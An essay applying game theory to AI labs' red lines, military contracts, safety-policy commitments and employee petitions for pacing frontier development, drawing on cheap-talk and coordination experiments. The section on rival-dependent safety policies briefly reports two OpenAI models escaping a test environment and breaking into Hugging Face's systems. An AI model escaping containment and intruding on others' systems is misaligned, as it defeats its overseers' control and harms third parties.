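In the last column, a lab that plans to sign prefers that B sign too. If it tells B that it will refuse and B believes it, B refuses, and the lab gets −6 as the only signer instead of −5. So only a lab that really plans to refuse wants B to believe its promise. The change also lowers p* to 0.25, so B needs much less convincing.

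Farrell and Rabin make a similar point about two firms that agree to restrict output. A firm that plans to cheat still wants its rival to hold back for a while, so an invitation to cooperate isn't normally self-signalling. It would be self-signalling if the punishment left a cheating firm sufficiently worse off than if the two had never cooperated.

In the contract example, the extra blame for signing alone has to exceed 4, half the value of the contract. A lab that signs alone may well be blamed somewhat more than one that signs along with its rivals. When every competitor has signed, employees who object can't move to a rival that refused, and journalists can't contrast the company with a principled competitor. Google's spokesperson defended its April agreement partly by pointing to the other companies doing the same work. Nobody has measured whether the extra blame is anywhere near half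 of what a classified contract is worth to a lab.

### What people do after promising

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues had people play an assurance game after announcing what they intended to do. If both players made the risky choice, they got 1,000 points each, while the safe choice earned 800 points whatever the other player did. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs reached the better outcome 0% of the time without announcements, 53% when one player made an announcement and 90% when both did.

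This game doesn't test Aumann's argument, because players who planned to play safe got 800 whatever their partner did, so they had nothing to gain by lying. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, therefore compared that game with a version of Aumann's, in which playing safe earned 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if the partner also played safe. They recruited 160 people in Manchester, who played ten rounds, each with a different partner. In the sessions with talk, both players announced their intentions through a computer before choosing.

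People promised to take the risk about equally often in the two games, but they kept their promises far more often in the first. When both players had announced the risky choice, both went through with it 137 of 148 times (93%) in the first game and 32 of 130 times (25%) in Aumann's game. In Aumann's game, talk also raised how often only one player took the risk, from 27% to 47%.

Charness found nearly the opposite. His 252 participants in Barcelona played games like Aumann's. In the main sessions, one player in each pair sent the other a note that said "I intend to play" and named a choice. Senders announced the risky choice 95% of the time, and after such a note both players took the risk in 282 of 315 cases.

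He then had senders make their choice before writing the note. Joseph Farrell had suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument was compelling when people decide first and talk afterwards, but much less clear when they talk first. The results support Farrell. Senders who announced the risky choice had made it only 57% of the time, and some groups cooperated in nearly every round while others almost never did.

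| Game | Who talks | Better outcome without talk | Better outcome with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues: no gain from lying | One player | 0% | 53% |
| The same game | Both | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues: no gain from lying | Both | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues: Aumann's game | Both | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness: Aumann's game, note before choice | One player | 16% | 86% |
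| Charness: Aumann's game, choice before note | One player | 13% | 38% |

Charness ran the Manchester version of Aumann's game with his own procedure, and pairs reached the better outcome 84% of the time, so the payoffs don't explain why Barcelona and Manchester differed. He suggests that a handwritten note may be more convincing than a message on a screen, that two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, or that students in the two cities may have had different expectations of their partners. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, concludes from the earlier results that talk works in these games by reassuring people and works best when both sides speak, though he calls the logic delicate. Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, find in a model of inexperienced players that two-way talk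 improves payoffs further in some games but does harm in others.

If a lab's p* is two-thirds, its decision depends on which experiment better predicts its rival's behavior. In Manchester, players in Aumann's game took the risk about half the time after both had promised to. A lab that expects its rival to be that reliable should sign. In Barcelona, senders who announced the risky choice before choosing kept their word about 94% of the time. A lab that expects that level of reliability should refuse. If blame is concentrated on a lone signer and p* is 0.25, the lab should refuse in both cases.

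Clark and colleagues also ran a game in which someone who played safe wanted the partner to play safe too, so announcements passed both tests. People were mostly honest, but only about half the announcements were for the risky choice, and play settled on the worse outcome. The researchers suspect that the 900 points each player got when both played safe was too close to the 1,000 they got when both took the risk. A player in that game needed to be 75% sure that the partner would take the risk, three times the figure for labs when blame falls on a lone signer. Still, the result is a warning about that remedy, because a nervous lab that doesn't want to sign alone has a good reason to announce honestly that it will sign.

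### Promises in a prisoner's dilemma

Talk seems to increase cooperation even where, in theory, it can't. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of experiments on social dilemmas found that people cooperated more when they could talk, although each would have gained by defecting. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis found the same. Farrell and Rabin suggest this happens because, when the stakes are moderate, many people get some satisfaction from cooperating with someone who cooperates back. Their real payoffs are then those of an assurance game, even if the payoffs set by the experimenter are not.

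Not every experiment shows this. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same written notes, and senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept 7 of 71 promises. He suggests that talk might be ranked by how personal it is, from computer signals to written messages to face-to-face conversation, because breaking a promise may feel worse when the two people have met. A corporate press release would rank low on that scale.

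The stakes are also much larger for firms, and the executive who makes a promise may not be the person who decides whether to keep it. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating a stranger out of a few dollars may feel obliged to take a contract for the sake of shareholders or several thousand colleagues. But firms have reputations and will deal with each other again, whereas the people in these experiments were anonymous and usually changed partners every round. A company may therefore lose something by breaking a public promise. If customers or staff would punish it for doing so, that punishment should be counted in the payoffs, and it gives a rival a better reason to believe the promise than the reluctance of students in a laboratory to break theirs.

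### Willing signers and frightened ones

So far each lab has known the other's payoffs. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two countries that each know their own cost of building new weapons but not the other's. Nearly all types of country would prefer that neither build, but would build if they expected the other to. A few types have such low costs that they would build regardless. In the contract dispute, building corresponds to signing, and the low-cost types correspond to labs with c below 3.

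A tiny number of willing builders can make everyone build. Suppose the cost of building weapons is spread evenly across countries from 0 to 100, a country without weapons loses 200 if its rival builds them, and a country that builds alone gains 0.37. Only 0.37% of countries would build whatever they expected their rival to do. But a country with a cost of 1 now builds too, because the small risk of losing 200 and the small gain from building alone together outweigh its cost. About 1.1% of countries are now building, which leads those with costs up to 2.6 to build, then 5.5, then 11, and so on until all of them do. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, without talk, this is the only equilibrium when costs are spread widely enough, however rare the willing builders are.

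Asking countries to declare their intentions doesn't obviously help, since every country wants its rival unarmed and would presumably claim to be peaceful. If the more aggressive half of countries said "Hawk" and the rest said "Dove", the spiral would still end with everyone building. But there is a stranger arrangement that works:

| What the countries say | What they do |
|---|---|
| Both say "Hawk" | Neither builds |
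| One says "Hawk", the other "Dove" | Both build |
| Both say "Dove" | Peaceful countries don't build, willing builders do |

Countries in the middle, which aren't set on building arms but are easily frightened into it, say "Hawk". They most want to know what the other side will do, and saying "Hawk" lets them find out, though it also leads to more arms races. The most peaceful countries won't accept more arms races, so they say "Dove". Countries set on building arms also say "Dove", because that gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival.

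This stops the spiral because each country had been afraid of countries slightly more nervous than itself. Once the nervous ones have identified themselves, a peaceful country that hears "Dove" only has to worry about the most aggressive ones. With the numbers above, about 5% of countries say "Dove" but are prepared to build anyway, 6.5% say "Hawk", and the other 88.5% are peaceful. Neither country builds in 79% of pairs, both build in 12%, and one builds alone in the remaining 9%.

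Cheap talk therefore identifies those who would build only out of fear, but not those who would build even if their rivals held back. Baliga and Sjöström show that this can't be avoided, because in any cheap-talk equilibrium that prevents some arms races, willing builders sometimes take advantage of peaceful rivals. Their historical example is the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one with no intention of complying.

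A lab that admits it would sign if its rivals did gives them some information, because a lab set on signing would rather they expected it to refuse. Rivals learn less from "We will never sign," because the most and least principled labs would both say it. This reasoning doesn't depend on a convention in which two labs each announce that they are inclined to sign and both refuse as a result, which is hard to picture.

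The arrangement also works only if few labs are willing to sign, and a buyer can make many willing by paying a premium to a lab that signs alone. Baliga and Sjöström agree that talk is useless in a true prisoner's dilemma.

### Reading OpenAI's memo

Sam Altman's memo of 26 February 2026 is a good test of these ideas, because OpenAI signed with the Pentagon a day later. Altman wrote only that OpenAI "would ask for" a contract that excluded the uses it opposed. Nothing in the memo would have been false if OpenAI had then accepted weaker terms, so a rival who read it as a promise to refuse them could have been misled without anyone lying.

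Vagueness like this is not evidence of bad faith. Farrell and Rabin describe a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which listeners can trust only rough claims from a speaker who would like to exaggerate a little. The further apart the speaker's and listeners' interests are, the rougher the claims have to be. Altman's memo was believable as a rough statement that OpenAI disliked the same uses as Anthropic, but it didn't indicate how much business OpenAI would give up over them.

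A declaration is also weaker when the company making it stands to gain from its rival's refusal. OpenAI's talks about classified work had sped up during Anthropic's dispute, sources told Axios. A lab hoping to take over Anthropic's work and a lab that sincerely shared its objections would both have been glad to see Anthropic stand firm, so public support for its red lines could have come from either. In OpenAI's favour, the company wrote in the same memo that it wanted a classified contract, which would be odd if it aimed to convince rivals that it would refuse.

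It also matters whether a company has already decided when it speaks. Altman told staff there would be more meetings the next day "before we decide what to do." If OpenAI was still undecided, he wasn't concealing a decision to sign, as a sender in Charness's reversed experiment could, but Google's executives also couldn't learn from him what OpenAI would decide.

Past conduct can make a declaration believable when its wording alone doesn't. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares letting players exchange messages with letting them see what others did in the previous round. Seeing past actions worked better where theory implied that players shouldn't believe the messages. By the evening of 26 February, Anthropic had been refusing for months. OpenAI had stayed out of classified work, but it said it was doing so only until its safeguards were ready, so its restraint was little evidence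 of what it would do afterwards.

Altman could have written that OpenAI would turn down any contract that didn't explicitly prohibit the two uses. Google would then have known what to expect, and could have pointed to a broken promise if OpenAI signed such a contract. But at c = 4, a lab that planned to sign one would also have had good reason to write that sentence.

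## How to bind a declaration with conditions, penalties and outside enforcement

Some labs have so little to lose by signing that even a perfectly believable promise from a rival won't stop them from signing. Suppose signing costs labs A and B only c = 1 each, and nothing else in the contract example changes. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B refuses | B signs |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −7, 2 |
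| A signs | 2, −7 | −2, −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. By signing, A gains 2 if B refuses and loses 5 less if B signs. But both labs prefer getting 0 each when both refuse to getting −2 each when both sign, so each has a reason to accept a penalty for signing if the other accepts it too.

### Posting a stake

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers can gain by giving up some of their options, as long as the other side sees them do it. One of his examples is a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. A seller who knows about the bet has a reason to accept $16,000.

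A lab could do something similar by placing a deposit with an independent body and forfeiting it if the lab signs without the red line. If both labs do this, a deposit above 2 turns the dilemma into an assurance game, and a deposit above 5 makes refusing the better choice whatever the rival does.

A lab that stakes something alone only hurts itself. If A stakes 3 and B stakes nothing, B still signs, so A signs too and gets −5 instead of −2. If A stakes 6, A refuses and gets −7, while B gets 2 and the dangerous use goes ahead. Schelling's buyer can safely bind himself alone because the seller still wants to sell him the house, but lab B gets its best outcome when A refuses.

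A can protect itself by agreeing to forfeit the stake only if it signs while B refuses. The table shows what happens when both labs accept the same terms.

| Penalty | Signs alone | Both sign | Refuses alone | Critical belief, p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | −7 | None: signing is dominant |
| 3 for any signature | −1 | −5 | −7 | 0.67 |
| 3 for signing alone | −1 | −2 | −7 | 0.83 |
| 6 for signing alone | −4 | −2 | −7 | 0.56 |
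| 6 for signing alone, paid to the lab that refused | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0: refusing is dominant |

The conditional stake costs nothing if both labs sign, but it has to be larger to give the same reassurance. If the stake is above 4, a promise to refuse is also self-signalling. Paying the forfeit to the other lab works best because it offsets most of what a lab loses by refusing alone. This version is also the most likely to alarm a competition lawyer, since rivals would be paying each other over a customer they have both turned away.

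A buyer such as a ministry can cancel out a penalty by reimbursing the lab. But it can refund money more easily than it can replace researchers who have resigned, so the threat of losing staff may hold a lab to its declaration better than a deposit would.

### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, compares two ways a leader can make a threat believable. He can *sink costs* by taking a loss now that he can't recover whatever happens next, such as the expense of mobilising troops. Or he can *tie his hands* by arranging to suffer a loss only if he backs down, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish him for abandoning. A lab would sink costs by closing the office that sells to the military. It would tie its hands by posting a stake it would lose if it broke its word, or by making its staff a promise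 they would resign over if it were broken.

Sunk costs can't solve the dilemma by themselves, because a lab still gains 2 by signing alone however much it has already spent. They can only show a rival what kind of lab it is dealing with. Suppose B has c = 4 and will refuse if it is convinced that A has c = 4 too. Convincing B is worth 5 to a sincere A, which then gets 0 instead of −5. It is worth only 4 to an A with c = 1, which then signs alone and gets 2 instead of −2. A sincere lab could therefore prove itself by spending 4.5 that it can't recover. It would still come out 0.5 ahead, while a lab with c = 1 would lose 0.5 by doing the same.

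A lab that ties its hands gives up much less, because it incurs no penalty if it keeps its word. Fearon found that leaders in his model did better on average by tying hands, although doing so also made war more likely. A lab runs a similar risk, because if it ties its hands and nobody follows, it has to refuse alone or accept the penalty.

### "We will refuse if you refuse"

Suppose A makes a binding contract with a trustee to refuse if B refuses, but keeps the right to sign if B signs. B now has to choose first. If B refuses, A must refuse too and B gets 0. If B signs, A signs and B gets −2. B therefore refuses, and A's conditional commitment has solved the dilemma without B promising anything. This works only if the contract is binding, because once B has refused, A would gain 2 by breaking it.

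Two conditional promises to refuse are less useful than one. If A and B each promise to refuse if the other does, both keep their promises if they both refuse, but also if they both sign, because neither has met the other's condition. If each waits for the other to refuse first, neither will refuse.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) avoids this problem by having each player's commitment respond to the other's commitment rather than to what the other eventually does. Two labs could each file with a trustee a document that reads roughly: "If the other lab has filed this same document, we refuse. Otherwise we may sign." The trustee only has to compare the documents, so the commitments aren't circular. If both labs file, both refuse and each gets 0. If either doesn't file, both are free to sign and each gets −2. Filing therefore never leaves a lab worse off,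 and it leaves the lab 2 better off if its rival also files.

Kalai and colleagues proved that, in any two-player game, conditional commitments can support any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself without a deal. In the example, that minimum is −2. Joint refusal and joint signing both qualify, as does a lottery in which A signs alone a quarter of the time and both refuse otherwise, which gives A an average of 0.5 and B −1.75. The theorem shows that a suitable agreement exists, but the labs still have to bargain over which one they want.

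With more than two labs, somebody also has to work out whose conditions hold. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) address this problem for climate policy in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*. They argue that most national pledges under the Paris Agreement are unconditional, which lets large polluters free-ride on everyone else's cuts. They propose that countries instead make binding commitments that depend on what others commit to. They were inspired by a compact among US states that promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough states have joined to decide the election, so a state can join early without risk.

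In a similar scheme for labs, A and B might each promise to refuse if at least two others do, while C and D each require at least three others. A registrar assumes that all four will refuse, removes any lab whose condition isn't met, and repeats the check until no more labs are removed. All four conditions are met here, so all four labs refuse. But if D requires four others because it is worried about a fifth lab, E, which has filed nothing, D drops out. C then has only two others, so it drops out too. That leaves A and B with only each other, so they also drop out, and no lab is bound to refuse.

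Protesters demanded a conditional commitment of this kind in July 2026, when they marched from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's. Sloan (2026) explains in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that they wanted every major lab's chief executive to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly did the same. An executive could promise this without risking pausing alone. An executive who refused would have to explain why, and it would be awkward to admit that the lab would keep racing even if everyone else stopped. But a promise alone binds nobody, and any lab could block this pause by refusing to join. The promise also doesn't specify who has to stop first, which a fixed date could settle.

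### Retaliating on the next contract

Labs that expect to deal with the same buyer for years can punish each other without a trustee. Suppose the contract comes up every year, and A and B both plan to refuse it until one of them signs, then sign every year after that. Let the *discount factor* δ be the value to a lab now of a payoff of 1 next year.

A lab that keeps refusing gets 0 every year, while one that defects gets 2 this year and −2 in every later year, which is worth 2 − 2δ/(1 − δ). Defecting is no better than refusing if that value is zero or less, which is true when δ is at least 0.5.

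Half sounds easy to reach, but δ depends on whether there will be another contract as well as on the lab's patience. If next year's payoffs are worth 90% of this year's and there is a 60% chance of another contract, δ is 0.54. If the chance is 50%, δ is 0.45 and each lab does better to defect. A buyer can therefore weaken the threat by rolling several years of work into one large award. Paying a lone signer a premium of 2 also raises the threshold, from 0.5 to 0.67. (The longer a defection stays secret, the more patient the labs have to be.)

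Permanent retaliation is also hard to believe. After a defection, both labs would rather go back to refusing than get −2 forever, so they have a reason to forgive. Shorter punishments deter only more patient labs. Three years of signing deters a defector if δ is at least 0.54, and two years if it is at least 0.62. One year doesn't deter any lab that discounts the future.

This punishment also requires labs to do what they object to. A lab with c above 6 refuses whatever its rivals do, so it can't credibly threaten to sign. When OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in February 2026, it had little reason to fear that Anthropic would retaliate by selling mass surveillance. The more sincerely a lab holds its red line, the less it can use this threat to make others hold theirs. Such a lab would have to punish defectors some other way, perhaps by hiring their unhappy staff.

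### Volunteers who accept punishment

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers choose whether to expose themselves to punishment. Two teams compete for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Following safety precautions reduces a team's payoff each round. A team that ignores them avoids that loss and moves 1.5 times as fast, but a disaster may wipe out everything it gains. Before the race, the teams can commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If one then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, though a partner that does so also loses some speed.

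The researchers simulated a population of 100 teams that tended to copy whichever strategies were doing well. At this speed, and with a prize this large, when the risk of disaster was between about 33% and 78%, teams would have done better if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spread. In the lower part of that range, the most successful strategy was to commit, be safe with a partner who also committed, and punish a partner who cheated. Teams using this strategy raced unsafely against anyone who wouldn't commit, so a team that stayed out of the agreement had no careful rival to exploit. At higher risks, most teams were safe without committing.

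The scheme works less well when punishment is inefficient. In simulations where punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams that committed and then cheated survived. When an institution punished cheats, a smaller penalty did less to reduce unsafe racing in the dilemma range. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheat's public reputation might be an effective punishment, and that legal contracts could enforce the commitments.

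Their case for letting teams opt out is less convincing. In the model, unsafe racing is the better outcome for everyone when the risk of disaster is below 33%, so a rule that punished all unsafe teams would be over-regulation. But a disaster in this model harms only the team that caused it, not its careful rival or the public, whereas in the contract example the harm h also falls on the lab that refused. Counting losses to rivals and the public would lower the risk at which safety becomes the better outcome and make the freedom to opt out look less attractive. There are also only a handful of leading labs, and they may not learn by copying one another as the simulated teams do.

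### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies' safety policies already include conditional commitments, but some of the conditions allow a company to do less. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we may adjust our requirements" if this happened. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to them. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

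OpenAI's clause can spread a defection, but it limits how far each lab can lower its safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and every lab is at 8 until one drops to 3. Labs with this clause could then drop to just above 3, but no lower unless the first lab dropped again. As in Sen's assurance problem, one careless developer is enough to let the others lower their safeguards.

The clause offers rivals only modest reassurance. It could deter a lab from weakening its safeguards, since OpenAI might follow, but it does not guarantee that OpenAI will keep its own safeguards strong if the other lab does, because OpenAI can rewrite its framework. OpenAI also judges for itself whether its conditions apply. In July 2026 it disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports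 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level of risk, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm whether the incident had reached that level. Axios reported that Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

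In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to guarantee safety in advance. According to Time, Anthropic promised to delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

If every lab promised to match its competitors, any common standard would satisfy the promise, including a very low one. A promise to slow down only while leading has a similar gap. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both made it and each thought the other was ahead, neither would have to slow down. A rival close behind Anthropic also learns that it could release Anthropic from the promise by catching up.

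The old pledge wasn't necessarily better at reassuring rivals, though. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that stops alone gets its worst outcome, so competitors had reason to doubt that Anthropic would stop. A weaker promise that a company will keep is more useful to them than a stronger one it will drop under pressure. But they also need to know that the promise will still be in force next year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Publishing the changes lets rivals track them, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from making more.

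### "Pacing the Frontier"

An outside authority could check that every lab was complying and apply the same penalty to each, so that they wouldn't have to punish one another. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of competing labs asked the US government to help make something like this possible by supporting an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control, and said that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone.

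They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan that the labs wanted a neutral party to verify any slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

The petition had 1,224 signatures the day after its release, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By one early count, which used headcounts from LinkedIn, 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

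Unlike the February letter about the Pentagon, this one quickly won employers' support. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted labs to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved.

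Rivals can learn little from an endorsement about which game a lab is playing, because even a lab in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone and still race until there is one. The petition was also easy to sign because it was vague. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to accept vagueness in exchange for so many prominent names, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, complained that the petition played down the risk of AI wiping out humanity.

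The government was an awkward choice of enforcer. It had spent the spring punishing Anthropic for refusing a contract. Nolan describes how, in the two months before the petition, it had also forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models, with few published rules. The government clearly had the power to hold back a lab, but the labs had less reason to expect it to treat them all alike.

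On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that government action would probably be too slow, though they did not regard a pact among companies as a substitute for it.

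Nine days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic would do this on its own, but it would limit the speed of progress only with others. Those limits would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and later with authoritarian governments.

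This is a sensible order, because no lab can rely on a conditional promise if it can't tell whether the others have met the condition. Evaluators who can report a breach also help hold a lab to its promise. But Amodei wrote that US labs could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, a condition that no American company controls (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

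Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei within nine hours. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their talk was either a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favour them, or an election-season trick. Sacks was right that a lab gives up very little by agreeing with an essay, but a lab can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone.

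Antitrust law also made a joint slowdown harder. Felstead (2026) had already warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent one. By 20 September, four consumers had sued the labs over an alleged agreement to slow AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". It had some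 features that earlier declarations lacked, since the companies acted together and in public, and xAI was among them. But a moral obligation adds to c only if a lab that broke it would lose staff, customers or its executives' peace of mind. In the c = 1 example, that loss would have to exceed 2 before either lab had any reason to refuse.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It also described Anthropic's first steps towards following these rules voluntarily. Amodei hoped to formalise these steps over time. Until that happens, Anthropic can change them, as it changed its scaling policy in February.

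## When employees' declarations change what their employer does

Employees who declare a red line can influence a contract in two ways. Their statements give rival labs evidence of what their employer will probably do, and a believable threat to resign raises c, the employer's own cost of signing. The lab can't stop its researchers from resigning, even though it can rewrite its safety policy at any time.

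A threat to leave can work even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose labs A and B have c = 1, and each signs regardless of what the other does. Each loses 0.2 for every 1% of its key staff, the people it would struggle to replace, who leave. In the table, the same share would leave at each lab.

| Key staff who would leave if their lab signed | c | Resulting game | Critical belief, p* |
|---|---|---|---|
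| None | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | None: signing is dominant |
| 10% | 3 | On the boundary | 1 |
| 15% | 4 | Assurance | 0.67 |
| 20% | 5 | Assurance | 0.33 |
| 30% | 7 | Refusing is dominant | 0 |

If just over 10% of a lab's employees threaten to leave, that is enough to create an assurance game, and just over 25% makes the lab refuse regardless of what its rival does. But executives will discount these threats. If they expect only half of the employees who threaten to leave to do so, more than 20% have to make the threat to create an assurance game.

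The threat also has to exist at both labs. If 24% of A's key staff would leave but nobody at B would, A's c is 5.8 and B's is still 1. B signs whatever A does, so A signs too and gets −6.8 instead of the −7 it would get by refusing. If 12% would leave at each lab, c is 3.4 for both, and joint refusal becomes an equilibrium. Between two labs of equal size, the same number of objectors achieves more when they are spread across both. This is a good argument for letters signed by staff at more than one company, like the one from Google and OpenAI staff.

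Timing matters as well. Once B has signed, just over 10% is no longer enough, and A's staff need more than 25%.

B also has to hear about the threat. If A's staff give their executives a private ultimatum, A's c may rise to 4 while B still thinks it is 1 and signs as a precaution. A public ultimatum changes both A's payoffs and B's beliefs. If A's executives have promised to refuse, it also makes that promise harder to break.

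### Why people who object stay silent

Rivals and executives can count only the employees who speak up, and many more may agree with those employees. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the term *preference falsification* for expressing a preference in public that differs from the one a person would express in a secret ballot. The paper is about revolutions that surprised almost everyone. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and he fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, had told close associates that the Shah would survive. *Now out of Never* (2011) makes the same argument about Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising.

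In Kuran's model, people weigh reputation against integrity when they choose which side to take in public. The more support a side has, the more taking it helps their reputation, and the further it is from what they really think, the more taking it hurts their integrity. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because one person among many hardly changes it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this keeps employees silent. Let x be how strongly an employee privately opposes a contract, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of colleagues who have publicly objected. Staying silent is worth 10(1 − S) in reputation and 10(1 − x) in integrity. Objecting is worth 10S in reputation and 10x in integrity. Objecting is better once S is above 1 − x, so an employee with x = 0.7 speaks up when more than 30% of colleagues have.

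Suppose people care half as much about integrity, so that it is worth 5(1 − x) or 5x. Objecting is then better only when S is above 0.75 − 0.5x. Even an employee who is completely opposed waits until a quarter of the office has spoken up. Nobody goes first, so the executives hear no objections even if every employee is opposed.

Google's researchers in London also had a legal reason to stay silent, because their contracts barred them from disparaging the company for life. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work, had been prepared to lose her job, but she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that "being sued by Google is different". After she went public, a Google executive told UK staff in November that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. IBTimes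 UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google would also ease the terms for new hires. Neither change obviously protects a current employee who wants to object and stay.

An employer can also make it harder for staff to learn how many colleagues agree with them. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google in an earlier dispute over military work, said the company afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In the example, closing such channels lowers each employee's estimate of S without changing anyone's opinion.

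### How one person can stop a cascade

Employees have different *thresholds* for objecting. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. He suggested strikes as one application, and expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

His main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else's threshold is at least 2.

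The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a "demented troublemaker". Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have acted by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when it reaches a share r at which F(r) = r. The average threshold doesn't determine that share, because a gap among the lowest thresholds can stop a cascade that nearly everyone would have joined.

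A short list of signatures can frighten a rival into signing, but it is poor evidence of what staff think. A letter with one name on it might have had 100 if one person had been slightly braver.

### Releasing names only at a threshold

An *assurance contract* takes effect only once a stated number of people have joined. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. Employees can sign a letter on similar terms. Someone outside the company checks that each signer works there, keeps the names secret, and publishes them only if enough people sign.

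Suppose 100 employees have the same thresholds as Granovetter's second crowd. An open letter gets one signature. With an assurance contract that releases the names once 50 people have signed, anyone with a threshold of 49 or lower can sign safely, because their name will appear only beside at least 49 others. Exactly 50 people qualify, so the contract releases their names. The employee with threshold 50 then signs, then the one with threshold 51, and so on until all 100 have signed. A target of 3 would also have worked, but a target of 2 would have attracted only the person who signed the open letter.

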